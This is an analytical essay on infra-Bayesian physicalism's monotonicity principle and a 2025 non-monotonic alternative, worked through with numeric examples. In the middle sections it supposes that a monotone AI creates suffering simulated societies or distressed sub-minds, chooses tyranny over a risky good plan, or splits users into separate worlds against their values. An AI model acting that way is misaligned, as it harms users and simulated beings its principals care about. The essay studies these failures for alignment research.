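The second claim is that the agent will avoid detailed simulations it would regret. If it wants to know something about a computation, but running that computation "could incur a significant loss", it can use heuristics to narrow down the answer instead. This is partial running, as in the earlier thunderstorm example.

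The second claim requires a loss that can rise when a simulation S runs, which a monotone loss can't do. With the outputs of programs held fixed, running S in full can't be worse than running it partially, which can't be worse than not running it at all. Giving the agent a non-monotone loss doesn't make it object to S, because its belief always allows for S to be running anyway.

Suppose the agent needs to predict how the person in S would answer a question, and a wrong prediction adds 0.1 to the loss. A rule of thumb is wrong at most one time in ten, so using it adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss. A full simulation is always right, but the designer has specified that running S adds 0.5 to the loss.

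| Method | Loss if the agent can be sure that the rule of thumb doesn't run S | Loss if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Full simulation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first column is for an agent that uses the rule of thumb described in the 2025 post, and the second is for an agent that uses the 2021 bridge transform. Under the rule of thumb, the worst case is that S runs somewhere regardless, so the agent loses 0.5 either way and runs the simulation because it is more accurate.

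Such an agent might still use the rule of thumb to save resources. If the simulation needed enough extra computing time to add 0.02 to the loss, the rule of thumb would have the lower loss, 0.51 compared with 0.52. The suffering would play no part in this choice, and the agent would run the simulation if more efficient computing brought the added loss below 0.01. If the simulated life were a happy one that the agent valued, the agent would have a reason to run the simulation even if it didn't need the answer.

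The principle can give simulated minds some protection against deletion, which can also count as mindcrime. For example, a reasoner might create thousands of people to test a prediction and erase them once it has the result. A monotone loss can count this against the agent, because the loss can fall as each life continues. The agent would then keep the simulations running unless it had a better use for the hardware. However, it could never count deletion as a benefit in itself, even for a simulated person in constant pain, and would end that simulation only to use the hardware for something else.

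*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists the avoidance of mindcrime among the advantages of physicalism in general, but the agent gets this advantage only from the new bridge transform introduced later in the post, which lets it conclude that a program isn't running. Even then, the designer has to supply a loss that specifies which programs suffer and how bad each one is. Physicalism removes only the need for a separate rule about the agent's own thoughts.

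## How badly would an AI with monotone values serve people whose values are not monotone?

AI developers usually want an AI to act on someone's values, and many people's values violate the monotonicity principle. Kosoy and Appel called the principle the most objectionable feature of their theory. They thought the default conclusion was that one must generalize the theory before using it for AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its users value. They then asked how bad the results of keeping the principle anyway would be.

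### A user who cares about a whole world

A physicalist loss has an advantage for alignment because it is easier to transfer from the user to the AI. It depends on (*y*, α), not on actions or observations. A loss that depended on those would need translating before the AI could use it, because a person acts with hands and sees with eyes, while an AI may act by printing text and see through a camera.

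In Kosoy and Appel's toy model, the user has a loss over complete histories of a cellular automaton, like the agent that wanted gliders. The AI somehow learns this loss and applies the best-world rule to it. Under this rule, the AI counts only the best history that the universe runs and assumes the worst about any part of that history that doesn't run. Kosoy and Appel argued that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best one for the user.

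A monotone AI can help the user prevent some suffering, even though it can't object to the suffering life S, because the user's loss in the toy model covers whole histories rather than separate lives. Suppose someone in the user's world could build a computer that simulates a life of agony. The user can give the history with this computer a much higher loss than the history without it. Running one history settles different facts from running the other, and neither set of facts contains the other, so the AI can share the user's preference and will then try to bring about the history without the simulation. It still can't object to the same agony somewhere that the history doesn't cover.

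### When the history might end

Kosoy and Appel described two situations in which the AI could choose wrongly. In one, it must choose between destroying everything and an even worse future. They argued that if these are the only options left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already.

Whether an event counts as destroying everything depends on the terms in which the user's loss is defined. If it is defined in terms of cells or atoms, a planet on which everyone has died still has a history, and the AI can rank that history above a brutal tyranny, as the user does. But Kosoy and Appel think people define most of what they value in terms of people and social interactions. If the loss uses only those terms, extinction ends the history, and the AI assigns extinction the loss of the worst continuation. The table shows this for one user, using invented losses.

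| Future | User's loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing society | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mediocre society | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Extinction | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mild tyranny | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Brutal tyranny | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The AI moves extinction to the bottom of the user's ranking and otherwise keeps the order. If it could choose among the available futures with certainty, it would choose the user's favourite whenever they included a flourishing or mediocre society, which supports Kosoy and Appel's reply.

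They did not discuss risky choices, where the reply is weaker. Suppose a plan leads to a flourishing society with 99 percent probability and to extinction with 1 percent. The AI overrates the loss from extinction by 0.5, so its loss for the plan is too high by only 0.005. Now suppose the user considers brutal tyranny far worse and gives it a loss of 100. The AI's loss for extinction also becomes 100, and its loss for the plan rises to about 1.1, while the user's is still about 0.1. If the only alternative is a guaranteed mild tyranny with a loss of 0.7, the AI chooses the tyranny. The user would much prefer the plan, and nothing had gone wrong before the AI made its choice.

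A designer could prevent this mistake by lowering the loss of both tyrannies to 0.5, the same as extinction, and the AI would then accept the plan. But it would accept a 1 percent chance of brutal tyranny just as readily, although the user would rather settle for a mediocre society than take that risk. If a user thinks some futures are far worse than extinction, a monotone AI must either overstate how bad extinction is or understate how bad those futures are.

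### Does the AI have a reason to create bad worlds?

The AI could also go wrong by creating several worlds with no causal contact between them, at least one good and some bad. Under the best-world rule, the bad worlds don't raise its loss. Kosoy and Appel replied that the AI usually seems to have no incentive to do this, because creating a bad world takes resources and gains the AI nothing if a better world already exists.

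This reply depends on the best-world rule. Suppose the AI's loss were a sum in which each world contributed its own loss minus 1, where 1 is the loss of the worst possible world. A mild tyranny with a loss of 0.7 would then lower the total by 0.3. The AI would have a reason to fill any spare capacity with mild tyrannies, as long as they differed from one another, even though the user considers each one worse than nothing.

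Even under the best-world rule, a bad world can provide useful information. Kosoy and Appel did not work through cases like the ones below. Suppose the AI has to choose among a thousand economic policies for the user's society. It can choose by rule of thumb, which gives a loss of 0.2, or test every policy on a detailed simulated society, which finds a policy with a loss of 0.1 but adds 0.01 for the computing. Some of the simulated societies suffer famines, and the user, who cares about simulated people too, would add 0.3 to the loss for those famines.

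| Method | AI's loss | User's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simulated trials | 0.11 | 0.41 |

The AI runs the trials if the loss it learned describes only the user's own society, because each simulated society is then a separate world. If the loss also covered what happens inside computers, the AI would count the famines and use the rule of thumb instead. Most of the trials test policies that the AI will reject, so this kind of search will probably produce many bad worlds.

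The AI can also create bad worlds as a by-product. Suppose the program that manages the user's power grid with the least computing contains minds in constant distress, and a version without the distress needs more computing, which adds 0.01 to the loss. If the learned loss doesn't cover the program's inner workings, the AI has no motive to prevent the distress, so it runs the first program for even a slightly lower loss.

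These examples assume that a detailed simulation of a mind is sometimes the most accurate tool for a task, or the one that uses the fewest resources. If rules of thumb nearly always work as well, Kosoy and Appel's reply holds. The toy model doesn't show how often they do.

The best-world rule causes a further problem that doesn't involve suffering. Suppose one of the trials simulates the complete history of a society under the best policy. The universe has then run a world with a loss of 0.1, so the AI has no reason to introduce the policy in the user's own society, because doing so can't lower its loss any further. A trial that stops early doesn't have this effect, because the AI assumes the worst about the rest of the history.

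Kosoy and Appel suggested a loss that counts only the copies of the agent in "baseline reality", but they did so for a different problem, in which a predictor simulates the agent. A similar restriction would make the AI look after the user's own society, but the AI would still give no weight to the simulated famines.

### Several users

Kosoy and Appel described one case where the AI does have an incentive to create bad worlds. If it serves several people and tries to compromise between their preferences, it might create a separate world for each of them. They warned that this could be much worse than the AI thinks, because one person's world might contain things that another considers atrocities.

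Suppose Alice loves bullfighting and Bob abhors it. In a shared world with a few restricted bullfights, each has a loss of 0.4. The AI could instead create one world full of bullfights for Alice and a second world with no bullfights for Bob. Each would then have a loss of 0.1 from their own world, but the many bullfights in Alice's world would add 0.8 to Bob's loss.

| Arrangement | Alice's loss | Bob's loss | Total |
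|---|---|---|---|
| One shared world | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Separate worlds, as the AI counts them | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Separate worlds, as Alice and Bob count them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

An AI that minimizes the total creates the separate worlds, although the shared world is better by the users' own standards. The AI judges each person's situation by the best world for that person, so it ignores Bob's objection to Alice's world. This mistake can happen whenever people care about what goes on outside their own world and separating them is easier than negotiating, even if their values aren't extreme.

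### Methods that don't learn the user's loss

Kosoy and Appel concluded only that the principle might not cause severe misalignment in practice. They said the question needed more careful analysis and that they could easily have overlooked ways for the AI to fail.

Kosoy and Appel also thought that the problems might be milder for methods that don't have to learn the user's loss, such as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) based on imitation. In this method, an AI learns to imitate a person, many copies of the imitator work together on harder tasks, and a new AI learns to imitate the whole group. They gave no reason for expecting milder problems, but a plausible one is that an imitator can copy a person's refusal to run a cruel simulation without anyone having to express that refusal as a loss on (*y*, α).

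### PreDCA and Physicalist Superimitation

The principle matters more for PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), an alignment protocol that Kosoy proposed within about a year of the 2021 work, because PreDCA relies on learning the user's values. The AI uses the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs, and a measure of intelligence to find which of those programs are agents. It then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing, and works out which are human. Finally, it infers what these people value from how they behave, and acts on that. In a review of her work, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment she knew, and called the apparent conflict between the monotonicity principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the underlying theory.

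In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and considered three ways to model the user:

- **The user is a physicalist agent with monotone values.** One would then have to explain why human values would turn out to be monotone on reflection, and Kosoy found that every explanation she could imagine required "biting bullets".
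- **The user is a Cartesian agent, and the AI reasons from the user's privileged viewpoint.** Kosoy had only an early sketch of such an AI.
- **The user is a Cartesian agent, but the AI is a physicalist.** The AI must translate the user's values into a monotone loss, as in the toy model.

Treating the user as a physicalist could also mislead the AI about what the user values. Suppose the user pays to switch off a simulation of a suffering person and gets nothing else in return. No monotone loss that depends only on which programs run can explain the payment, so the AI would have to attribute it to a mistake or another motive.

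Kosoy acknowledged that an AI that translates the user's values would not really be aligned with them, because the user might place negative value on running certain computations and the AI would ignore this. She added, hesitantly, that the difference might not be significant, since the AI has no strong incentive to run those computations. This is essentially the argument from 2021, so the examples of simulated trials and by-products count against it too. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy described monotonicity as by far the biggest issue with the theory and therefore with the protocol.

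Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, objected that the AI can give only positive value to computations and will therefore always choose to run more of them, contrary to human intuition. This is slightly too strong, because the principle also lets the AI be indifferent to a computation. But Soto was right that the AI can't give a computation negative value. Soto thought that changing this would take a theoretical breakthrough, not an ad hoc repair.

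Soto also worried that PreDCA builds one understanding of computations into the AI's architecture, while users keep their own ethical intuitions about computations. For example, a user may believe that two identical copies of a suffering person are worse than one, but the number of copies isn't well defined in the theory. The AI could then misread the user's values, even if the theory is right about computations and the user is wrong.

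## Can human preferences be squared with the principle?

Many people would rather die than suffer endless torture, and many would want a mind in agony not to exist even if they could never meet it. Both preferences violate the monotonicity principle. A reader of the 2021 work asked Kosoy how her theory could model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. She replied that she didn't know, but listed possible answers, ordered from "boring" to "weird".

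The work lists four possibilities in rough order of plausibility. One is that something is wrong with the formalism. The other three do not require changing the mathematics: humans may not be perfect physicalists, it may never be certain that death is final, or the odd consequences of the principle may be correct.

Two invented cases test these replies. A prisoner faces torture for the rest of his life and would rather die. On a scale from 0 to 1, he gives the torture a loss of 1 and death a loss of 0.5. A donor learns that a probe in another galaxy is about to switch on a simulated mind in permanent agony. Nothing else will ever use the probe's computer, and no news of the mind will reach her, but she would pay to keep it from running. Under the principle, a selfish agent can't rank torture below death, and no agent can rank a universe with the distant mind below the same universe without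 it.

### Humans may not be perfect physicalists

Kosoy and Appel think the most plausible answer is that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Perfect physicalists obey the principle, so human preferences that violate it don't count against the theory. Evolution didn't require humans to be physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically privileged.

It is easy to accept that humans are not perfect physicalists. But perfect physicalists must follow the monotonicity principle only if they have the one-sided beliefs of the 2021 theory. Someone who doubts that an ideal agent would have such beliefs can reject the principle and still agree that humans fall short of the ideal.

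Kosoy and Appel concluded that one may need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Such a theory could represent the prisoner's basic preference, because a Cartesian loss can give any number to any sequence of actions and observations. For example, it can give a loss of 1 to a lifetime of torture and 0.5 to a sequence that goes blank early and stays blank.

The difficulty comes when the universe contains several copies of the prisoner. Suppose his jailer offers to duplicate him, release one copy (a loss of 0.1) and torture the other (a loss of 1). A physicalist with the best-off-copy rule counts only the 0.1 and accepts. A Cartesian prisoner wants to know which copy he will be, but he can't learn this from a complete physical description of the jail, because both copies will be there. Kosoy and Appel suggest adding a "theory of epiphenomena" (things that have no effect on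 the physical world) to each physicalist hypothesis. This theory would predict which of several copies "I" will experience.

The prisoner's choice depends on what this extra theory predicts:

| Chance of being the tortured copy | Expected loss if he accepts | Loss if he chooses death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.325 | 0.5 | Accept |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Death |

He is indifferent when the chance is 4/9. No physical experiment could show which row is right, since the same two copies exist in both. The extra theory also works much like a bridge rule, which physicalism was meant to make unnecessary. These drawbacks matter little if the aim is only to describe humans, who may well think this way.

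The donor is harder to accommodate, because she observes the same things whether or not the distant mind runs. A Cartesian loss could penalize her for keeping her money after she reads about the probe, but it would penalize her just as much if the probe had broken down years before. So a theory of Cartesian agents would explain the prisoner's fear of torture but not the donor's concern about whether the distant mind runs.

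One could drop the Cartesian theory and say only that humans are a different, messier kind of agent. The donor's wish would then not be puzzling, but the theory would not explain it.

Even if the reply correctly describes people as they are, they may still ask whether to keep their preferences. Kosoy made this question more pressing around the end of 2022, when she reviewed the 2021 work and called infra-Bayesian physicalism her best guess about the type of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge to. She gave no proof of this conjecture. If it holds for the monotone version of the theory, the prisoner and the donor would lose their preferences as they became better at reasoning. They might take this as a reason to give the preferences up now, or they might equally well take the strength of their preferences as evidence that advanced minds won't converge to monotone physicalism.

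### Death may not be final

Another reply in the 2021 work keeps the loss monotone and explains the prisoner's choice by his beliefs. Death is irreversible, so an agent has no past experience of it that could make it certain of what follows. If the agent's prior is non-dogmatic, meaning that it doesn't rule out any hypothesis, it gives some probability to outcomes that look like death but aren't. Some of these "afterlives" are better than the worst possible life, so dying is better on average than that life. On this account, people who prefer death to torture have a prior biased towards not believing in death.

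Suppose torture has a loss of 1 and final death also has a loss of 1, as the principle requires if the torture is as bad as a life can be. The prisoner gives 99 percent of his prior to the hypothesis that death is final and 1 percent to a hypothesis on which he continues with a loss of 0.2. The expected loss of dying is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992.

This is lower than 1, so he chooses death. The loss for final death is still the highest possible, so his choice doesn't violate the principle.

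The calculation works only if the prisoner has a separate hypothesis under which the afterlife certainly takes place. Every hypothesis allows for additional computations, including ones that would continue the prisoner's life, but the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, so it ignores an afterlife that is merely possible.

The resulting preference is also very weak. Death is better than torture by only 0.008, so the prisoner would choose torture with enough relief to lower its loss to 0.99. The table shows how probable the continuation must be for him to prefer death to lives that are not maximally bad.

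| Loss of the life he would escape | Probability above which he prefers death |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 1.25% |
| 0.90 | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 62.5% |

Someone who would choose death over a life with a loss of 0.9 must therefore give a pleasant afterlife a probability of more than one in eight. Some religious people do, but plenty of people who expect nothing after death would make the same choice. The reply implies that they hold a belief they sincerely deny.

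Torture usually ends in death too, which weakens the preference further. Take the earlier ten-day agent, whose loss is 0.1 for each bad day, and suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the days remaining after its apparent death are good. Dying at once has an expected loss of 0.99. Four days of torture followed by death has an expected loss of 0.994, because the possible afterlife is four days shorter. If the agent had a thousand days and each bad day added 0.001, the difference would shrink from 0.004 to 0.00004. A prisoner who expected to die anyway would be almost indifferent to four days of torture first.

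Adding a hell is another way to distinguish a belief in afterlives from a real preference for death. Suppose the prisoner comes to believe there is a 1 percent chance of endless torture after death, and takes this 1 percent from the probability that death is final. If final death has a loss of 1, as the principle requires, the expected loss of dying stays at 0.992, because hell is no worse than the final death it replaces. If final death has a loss of 0.5, as the prisoner originally said, the expected loss rises from 0.497 to 0.502. The prospect of hell therefore never deters a monotone agent from dying, though it generally deters people who fear hell. The thought that death is final can also comfort someone in agony, but if they wanted to die only because of a possible afterlife, it should remove their reason to die.

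Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish. Such an agent can never be certain that everything it values has been destroyed, even when it appears to have been, so it may prefer apparent destruction to the worst possible world in the hope that something better survives. This could give the donor a reason to switch off a running mind if she thinks there is a small chance that the same person will continue in comfort somewhere else.

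In the original case, the probe hasn't yet switched the mind on, so preventing it from starting involves no death to be uncertain about and no interrupted life for another world to continue. The case also excludes anything good running on the probe's computer instead, and the donor would still want to prevent the agony.

The reply also doesn't address why the donor's payment can't matter to a monotone agent. The worst case for her is that this mind is already running in the kind of hidden structure Kosoy described to Filan. Since the number of copies doesn't count, running it once more on the probe would change nothing. Doubting that death is final doesn't help her rule out the hidden mind.

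### Accepting the consequences

Kosoy and Appel's last suggestion is to "bite the bullet" and accept the odd consequences as correct. On this view, the two preferences are mistakes, so there is no need to explain them away. It implies that the prisoner should regard a lifetime of torture as no worse than death, and as better than death if it includes even one hour that he values, and that the donor should keep her money.

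The main support for the principle is the argument from refinement, and nobody has proved that learning requires the refinement properties. People do sometimes give up a moral intuition because a well-supported theory contradicts it, but the prisoner and the donor would have to give up very strong convictions because of a conjecture about learning.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, the critical post from April 2023, reports that Kosoy sometimes considers accepting the principle's consequences, and gives one of her arguments that this might not be horrible in practice. The argument is that an AI would create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness, which is an appeal to opportunity cost like the earlier reply about bad worlds. The post's author strongly opposes this reasoning.

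The argument is about how often a monotone agent would act badly, and it may be right when resources are scarce and could be put to a happy use. It doesn't show that the prisoner or the donor is mistaken. The prisoner's death would free no resources for his own happiness, so the only opportunity he would lose by dying is the rest of his life. The donor can't use the probe's computer for anything else, so letting the mind run wouldn't displace a better use. If she kept her money, she could spend it on something pleasant, so the argument would even favour letting the mind suffer.

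A defender of the principle might point out that other theories also give strange results in a very large universe. If the universe contains huge numbers of every possible torture and pleasure, one more of either may seem to make little difference. The critical post discusses this defence. Its author admits to being confused about such universes, but sees no reason to expect more copies of a torture than of a child eating an ice cream.

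For example, suppose that the importance of an event grows as the square root of the number of copies, and that a first torture is a million times as bad as a first ice cream is good. If a hundred trillion copies of an event already exist, one more adds only about one twenty-millionth as much as the first did. If both events already have that many copies, a new torture is still a million times as important as a new ice cream, so one should refuse to accept the torture in exchange for the ice cream. The infra-Bayesian agent, however, assumes that only the torture already has all those copies. The new torture then counts for only a twentieth as much as the ice cream, and the agent accepts the trade. Anyone who endorses this choice must justify the lopsided assumption by something other than the size of the universe.

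In a reply to the post, Kosoy said she was not calling for anyone to build a "sovereign AI" (one that acts on its own judgement) on the first philosophical assumptions that came to mind. She presented the assumptions as directions for research and said nobody was close to having enough confidence in them. The principle is therefore a hypothesis to investigate, and nobody has to act on it yet.

### Is the wish not to exist an evolved shortcut?

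Accepting the principle would be more attractive if one could explain why so many people mistakenly have preferences it forbids. A commenter on Kosoy's review proposed an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors sometimes faced situations that could reduce their chances of reproducing almost to zero, and avoiding these was more important than almost anything else. Evolution therefore gave humans signals that can produce "subagents", parts of the mind obsessed with avoiding certain kinds of intense suffering.

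According to the commenter, this shortcut works well in ordinary circumstances but can also make a person want to die, mainly in situations so bad that an ancestor would have had few descendants anyway. Natural selection would have acted only weakly against the wish in those cases, whereas it should have removed a tendency to suicide among people with good prospects. The commenter doubted that the preference would survive full reflection, and thought that if evolution could build brains with unlimited computing power, it would never produce agents that preferred not to exist.

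The commenter called all this "handwave-y" and didn't claim much confidence in it. It may explain how the prisoner came to prefer death, but it doesn't settle whether his preference is a mistake. Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, and people routinely reject that standard for their own lives, for example when they use contraception. The last step is too strong even as a claim about evolution, because selection can favour an animal that dies to save its relatives. A honeybee worker usually dies when it stings a mammal in defence of the hive.

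The evolutionary explanation accounts for the donor's wish only if sympathy leads her to extend the dread of her own suffering to others, since no ancestor's reproduction depended on a mind in another galaxy. That may be true, but a wish for distant strangers to be happy presumably has a similar origin. If such an origin discredits the donor's wish, it also discredits the wish for strangers to be happy, which the monotonicity principle allows. The evolutionary explanation therefore gives no reason to reject only the preferences that the principle forbids.

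The same commenter found some support for the principle in *Anthropic Bias*, a book about reasoning from the fact of one's own existence. Several paradoxes in the book had led the commenter to think that "amount of existence" might be the fundamental quantity in reality. A theory in which more computation is never worse seemed to fit this idea, which made the commenter slightly more confident in the theory. But the fit is looser than it seems, because a physicalist agent doesn't count copies, so "amount" could refer only to the variety of computations that run.

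### Kosoy's assessment and the alternative of 2025

In her review from around the end of 2022, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She added that her thinking had changed a little since 2021. She had found no new problems with the framework, but she had also made little progress on its open problems, having worked mostly on other parts of infra-Bayesianism.

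In 2021, Kosoy and Appel gave a practical reason to keep studying monotone agents despite the objection. They hoped that if a natural extension of the theory allowed other preferences, they might discover it along the way. If they found none, they would at least know better what a satisfactory theory had to achieve. On 2 April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement.

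## Can the framework be changed so that the principle no longer holds, and at what price?

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel mentioned that the principle could be removed by keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform and their mixtures. The maximal points are the measures under which as little as possible runs. They called this a "cheap" escape and did not pursue it, because they expected that losing the refinement properties would harm learning.

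*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* turns the same idea into a full set of definitions. Marcus Ogren wrote the post and credits Kosoy with all of its mathematics. The post defines which beliefs about running programs are coherent, then adds a step that keeps the maximal points within that definition. An agent with these beliefs can be certain that a program isn't running.

### Which beliefs are coherent?

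In the 2021 theory, a belief about the pairs (*y*, α) had to be one that the bridge transform could produce, so it was always downward closed. The new requirement is weaker. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution over these pairs that meets two conditions:

1. Every measure gives weight only to pairs in which *y* belongs to α.
2. Take any measure in the belief and any rule *s* that replaces each *y* with *s*(*y*). Leave α as it is, and discard the weight of every pair in which *s*(*y*) is not in α. The measure that remains must also belong to the belief.

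The second condition resembles the test in the bridge transform, except that it keeps α and compares the result with the belief itself. The bridge transform's test drops α at the end and compares the result with a hypothesis about physics.

Suppose a program can return 1, 2 or 3, and the belief contains a measure with all its weight on (1, {1, 2, 3}), where the program returns 1 but doesn't run. The belief must then also contain the measures with all their weight on (2, {1, 2, 3}) and on (3, {1, 2, 3}). If the measure instead has all its weight on (1, {1}), the belief doesn't need matching measures for 2 and 3, because {1} contains no other output. So the agent can be sure of a program's output only if the program runs.

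Neither condition requires the belief to allow for more computations. For a program S that returns 0 or 1, the set of all measures on (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}) satisfies both conditions, and S doesn't run under any of these measures.

The second condition also links programs. Suppose a computer runs Q only if P returns 1. An agent might want to believe that when P returns 0, neither program runs. The corresponding pair is (00, Γ), and changing P's output turns it into (10, Γ), in which P returns 1 and Q still doesn't run. That contradicts what the agent believes about the computer, so the agent has to conclude that P runs. Kosoy says roughly that if P's output determines whether Q runs, then P must run too, and that logically equivalent programs either both run or both don't. If P has more than two possible outputs, it may only have to run partially.

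The intersection of any number of computationalist hypotheses is also a computationalist hypothesis, and so is any mixture of finitely many, whereas not all such operations preserve the 2021 condition. Ogren counts this as weak evidence that the concept of a computationalist hypothesis is natural.

### The conservative bridge transform

An agent still needs a way to get from a theory of physics to a belief about what runs. The conservative bridge transform starts from the same physicalist hypothesis Θ as the original, which Ogren calls the liberal bridge transform. It has five steps:

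1. Apply the original transform to get Br(Θ).
2. Keep only the maximal measures. A measure is maximal if adding weight to it, or moving weight to triples with the same *y* and *x* but a larger α, always leads outside Br(Θ).
3. Apply every rule *s* to each maximal measure, discarding weight wherever *s*(*y*) is not in α, and include the results.
4. Add all mixtures and limit points.
5. Add every measure that is nowhere larger than one already included.

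The outcome is CBr(Θ), and dropping the physical state *x* from it gives the agent's belief about the pairs (*y*, α).

The second step is the essential one. It favours larger sets α, so, as Kosoy explains it, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The third step is needed because changing the outputs in a maximal measure can produce one that is not maximal, and a coherent belief has to contain both. The last two steps only make the result an ultracontribution.

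*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that this procedure fits the definition of a coherent belief exactly. For any Θ, dropping the physical states from CBr(Θ) leaves a computationalist hypothesis (Proposition 2). If one starts with a computationalist hypothesis and treats its sets α as the physical states, the transform returns the same hypothesis (Proposition 3). This is because a physical state that consists of certain facts about programs gives a reason for exactly those facts to hold, so the transform neither adds nor removes any.

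It follows directly that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative bridge transform of some hypothesis about computations and physics (Corollary 1). The original transform could produce only the downward-closed ones. The agent can therefore now get from a description of physics to beliefs on which some program certainly doesn't run.

### The three buttons again

The agent had a loss of 1 if program S ran. One button left the computer off, another started the light, and a third displayed S's output on a screen. Under the 2021 transform, the agent's worst-case loss was 1 for all three buttons.

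If the computer stays off, the only physical state is compatible with both outputs. The original transform allows four triples, with α equal to {0, 1} or to the true output alone. Any weight on the smaller sets can move to {0, 1}, so the maximal measures put all their weight there. S doesn't run under any of these measures, whichever output it has, so the worst-case loss is 0.

Suppose the state also records what controls the light, either a random process (with probability 0.7) or a wire carrying S's output (with probability 0.3).

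| Physical state | If S returns 0 | If S returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random process, light on | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random process, light off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wire, light on | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wire, light off | 0.3 | 0 |

The light comes on with probability 0.2 or 0.5, as before. The upper two states are equally likely for both outputs, so S does not run there in the maximal measures. The lower two states each reveal the output, so S must run there, with a total weight of 0.3. Changing the outputs can only remove some of this weight, so the worst-case loss is 0.3.

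The screen reveals the output in every state, so S always runs and the loss is 1.

| Button | Worst-case loss, original transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Computer off | 1 | 0 |
| Light | 1 | 0.3 |
| Screen | 1 | 1 |

The agent now leaves the computer off, and would do so even if pressing the button added 0.01 to the loss.

If the physical state records only whether the light is on, the worst-case loss for the light is at least 0.48. Every complete probability distribution in the new belief still has S running with probability 0.3, but the second step also keeps some incomplete measures, because adding weight to them anywhere would make them fail the test. One of these puts 0.48 on the light being off while S runs and returns 0. It also puts 0.2 on S returning 1 without running while the light is on, and 0.2 on S returning 1 without running while the light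 is off. The worst-case loss is still below 1, so the order of the buttons doesn't change.

The opposite agent, which wants S to run, has losses of 1, 0.7 and 0, the same as under the original transform. The two transforms also agree for any non-negative loss that obeys the monotonicity principle, though the post doesn't state this. Such a loss is highest where as little as possible runs, and the conservative transform keeps those cases and adds nothing that the original belief excluded. The transforms still agree when the agent supposes that it follows a policy under the fair definition, because the fair test gets easier to pass as α grows. Monotone agents can therefore switch to the conservative transform without changing their choices.

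### What the agent can now want

Without the monotonicity principle, a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that many other kinds of loss become possible. If the two copies have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, an agent that averages them has a loss of 0.5 when both run and 0.1 when only the better-off copy does, so it would accept up to 0.4 of added loss to keep the worse-off copy from running. An agent that counts only the worst-off copy would accept up to 0.8.

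Death no longer has to be the worst outcome either. The prisoner who gave death a loss of 0.5 and lifelong torture a loss of 1 can keep both numbers. The donor can pay to stop the distant mind, because her payment lowers the loss as long as her hypothesis gives no reason for that mind to run anywhere else. The humane agent, offered a happy life and a suffering life together or neither, ran both under the 2021 transform. It can now choose neither, which has a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for running both.

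The designer also loses a safeguard, because the monotonicity principle ruled out wanting an empty universe for its own sake. Given a negative utilitarian loss, the old agent was indifferent between all its options, but the new agent would choose an empty universe over a flourishing one that contained a single suffering program. Only a careful choice of loss now prevents this.

### When narrowing a hypothesis adds a possibility

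The conservative transform has neither of the two refinement properties. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a small counterexample in which ruling out possibilities in a hypothesis adds a possibility to the belief about what runs. In it, a program returns 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. The table lists the pairs that can receive weight.

| Hypothesis | Original transform | Conservative transform |
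|---|---|---|
| The output may be 1 or 2 | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}), (1, {1}), (2, {2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| The output is 1 | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

Under the wider hypothesis, the agent with the conservative transform is certain that the program isn't running. After narrowing the hypothesis to output 1, it is certain that the program is running, which its earlier belief had excluded. If it dislikes the program, its worst-case loss rises from 0 to 1. With the original transform, the loss would have been 1 under both hypotheses.

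The wider hypothesis in this example contains every possible measure, so it represents complete ignorance. The original transform preserves that ignorance by allowing every combination. Ogren points out that the conservative transform instead turns the hypothesis into a confident claim that computations and physics have no connection.

One can defend the change of mind. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel asked whether it is objective which facts about programs the universe settles, given that this depends on the agent's hypothesis. Part of their reply was that the agent belongs to the physical universe, so once it has learned a fact, the universe contains a record of that fact. On this view, an agent that has worked out the program's output lives in a world that settles it, though it may not have lived in one before.

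The defence explains why the second belief is right, but the first belief ruled out something that could happen. An agent that was going to learn the output should not have been certain that nothing in its world would ever settle what the output would be.

### When a closer look reverses the answer

Describing the same world in finer detail causes more trouble. The post gives no example of this failure, but one can be constructed with program S. Suppose the physical state is either "shows 0" or "shows 1" and always matches S's output. Merging the two states into a single state, "there is a screen", describes the same world without mentioning what the screen displays.

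| Description | Pairs that can receive weight | Does S run? | Worst-case loss if the agent dislikes S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine: the screen shows 0 or 1 | (0, {0}), (1, {1}) | Certainly | 1 |
| Coarse: there is a screen | (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}) | Certainly not | 0 |

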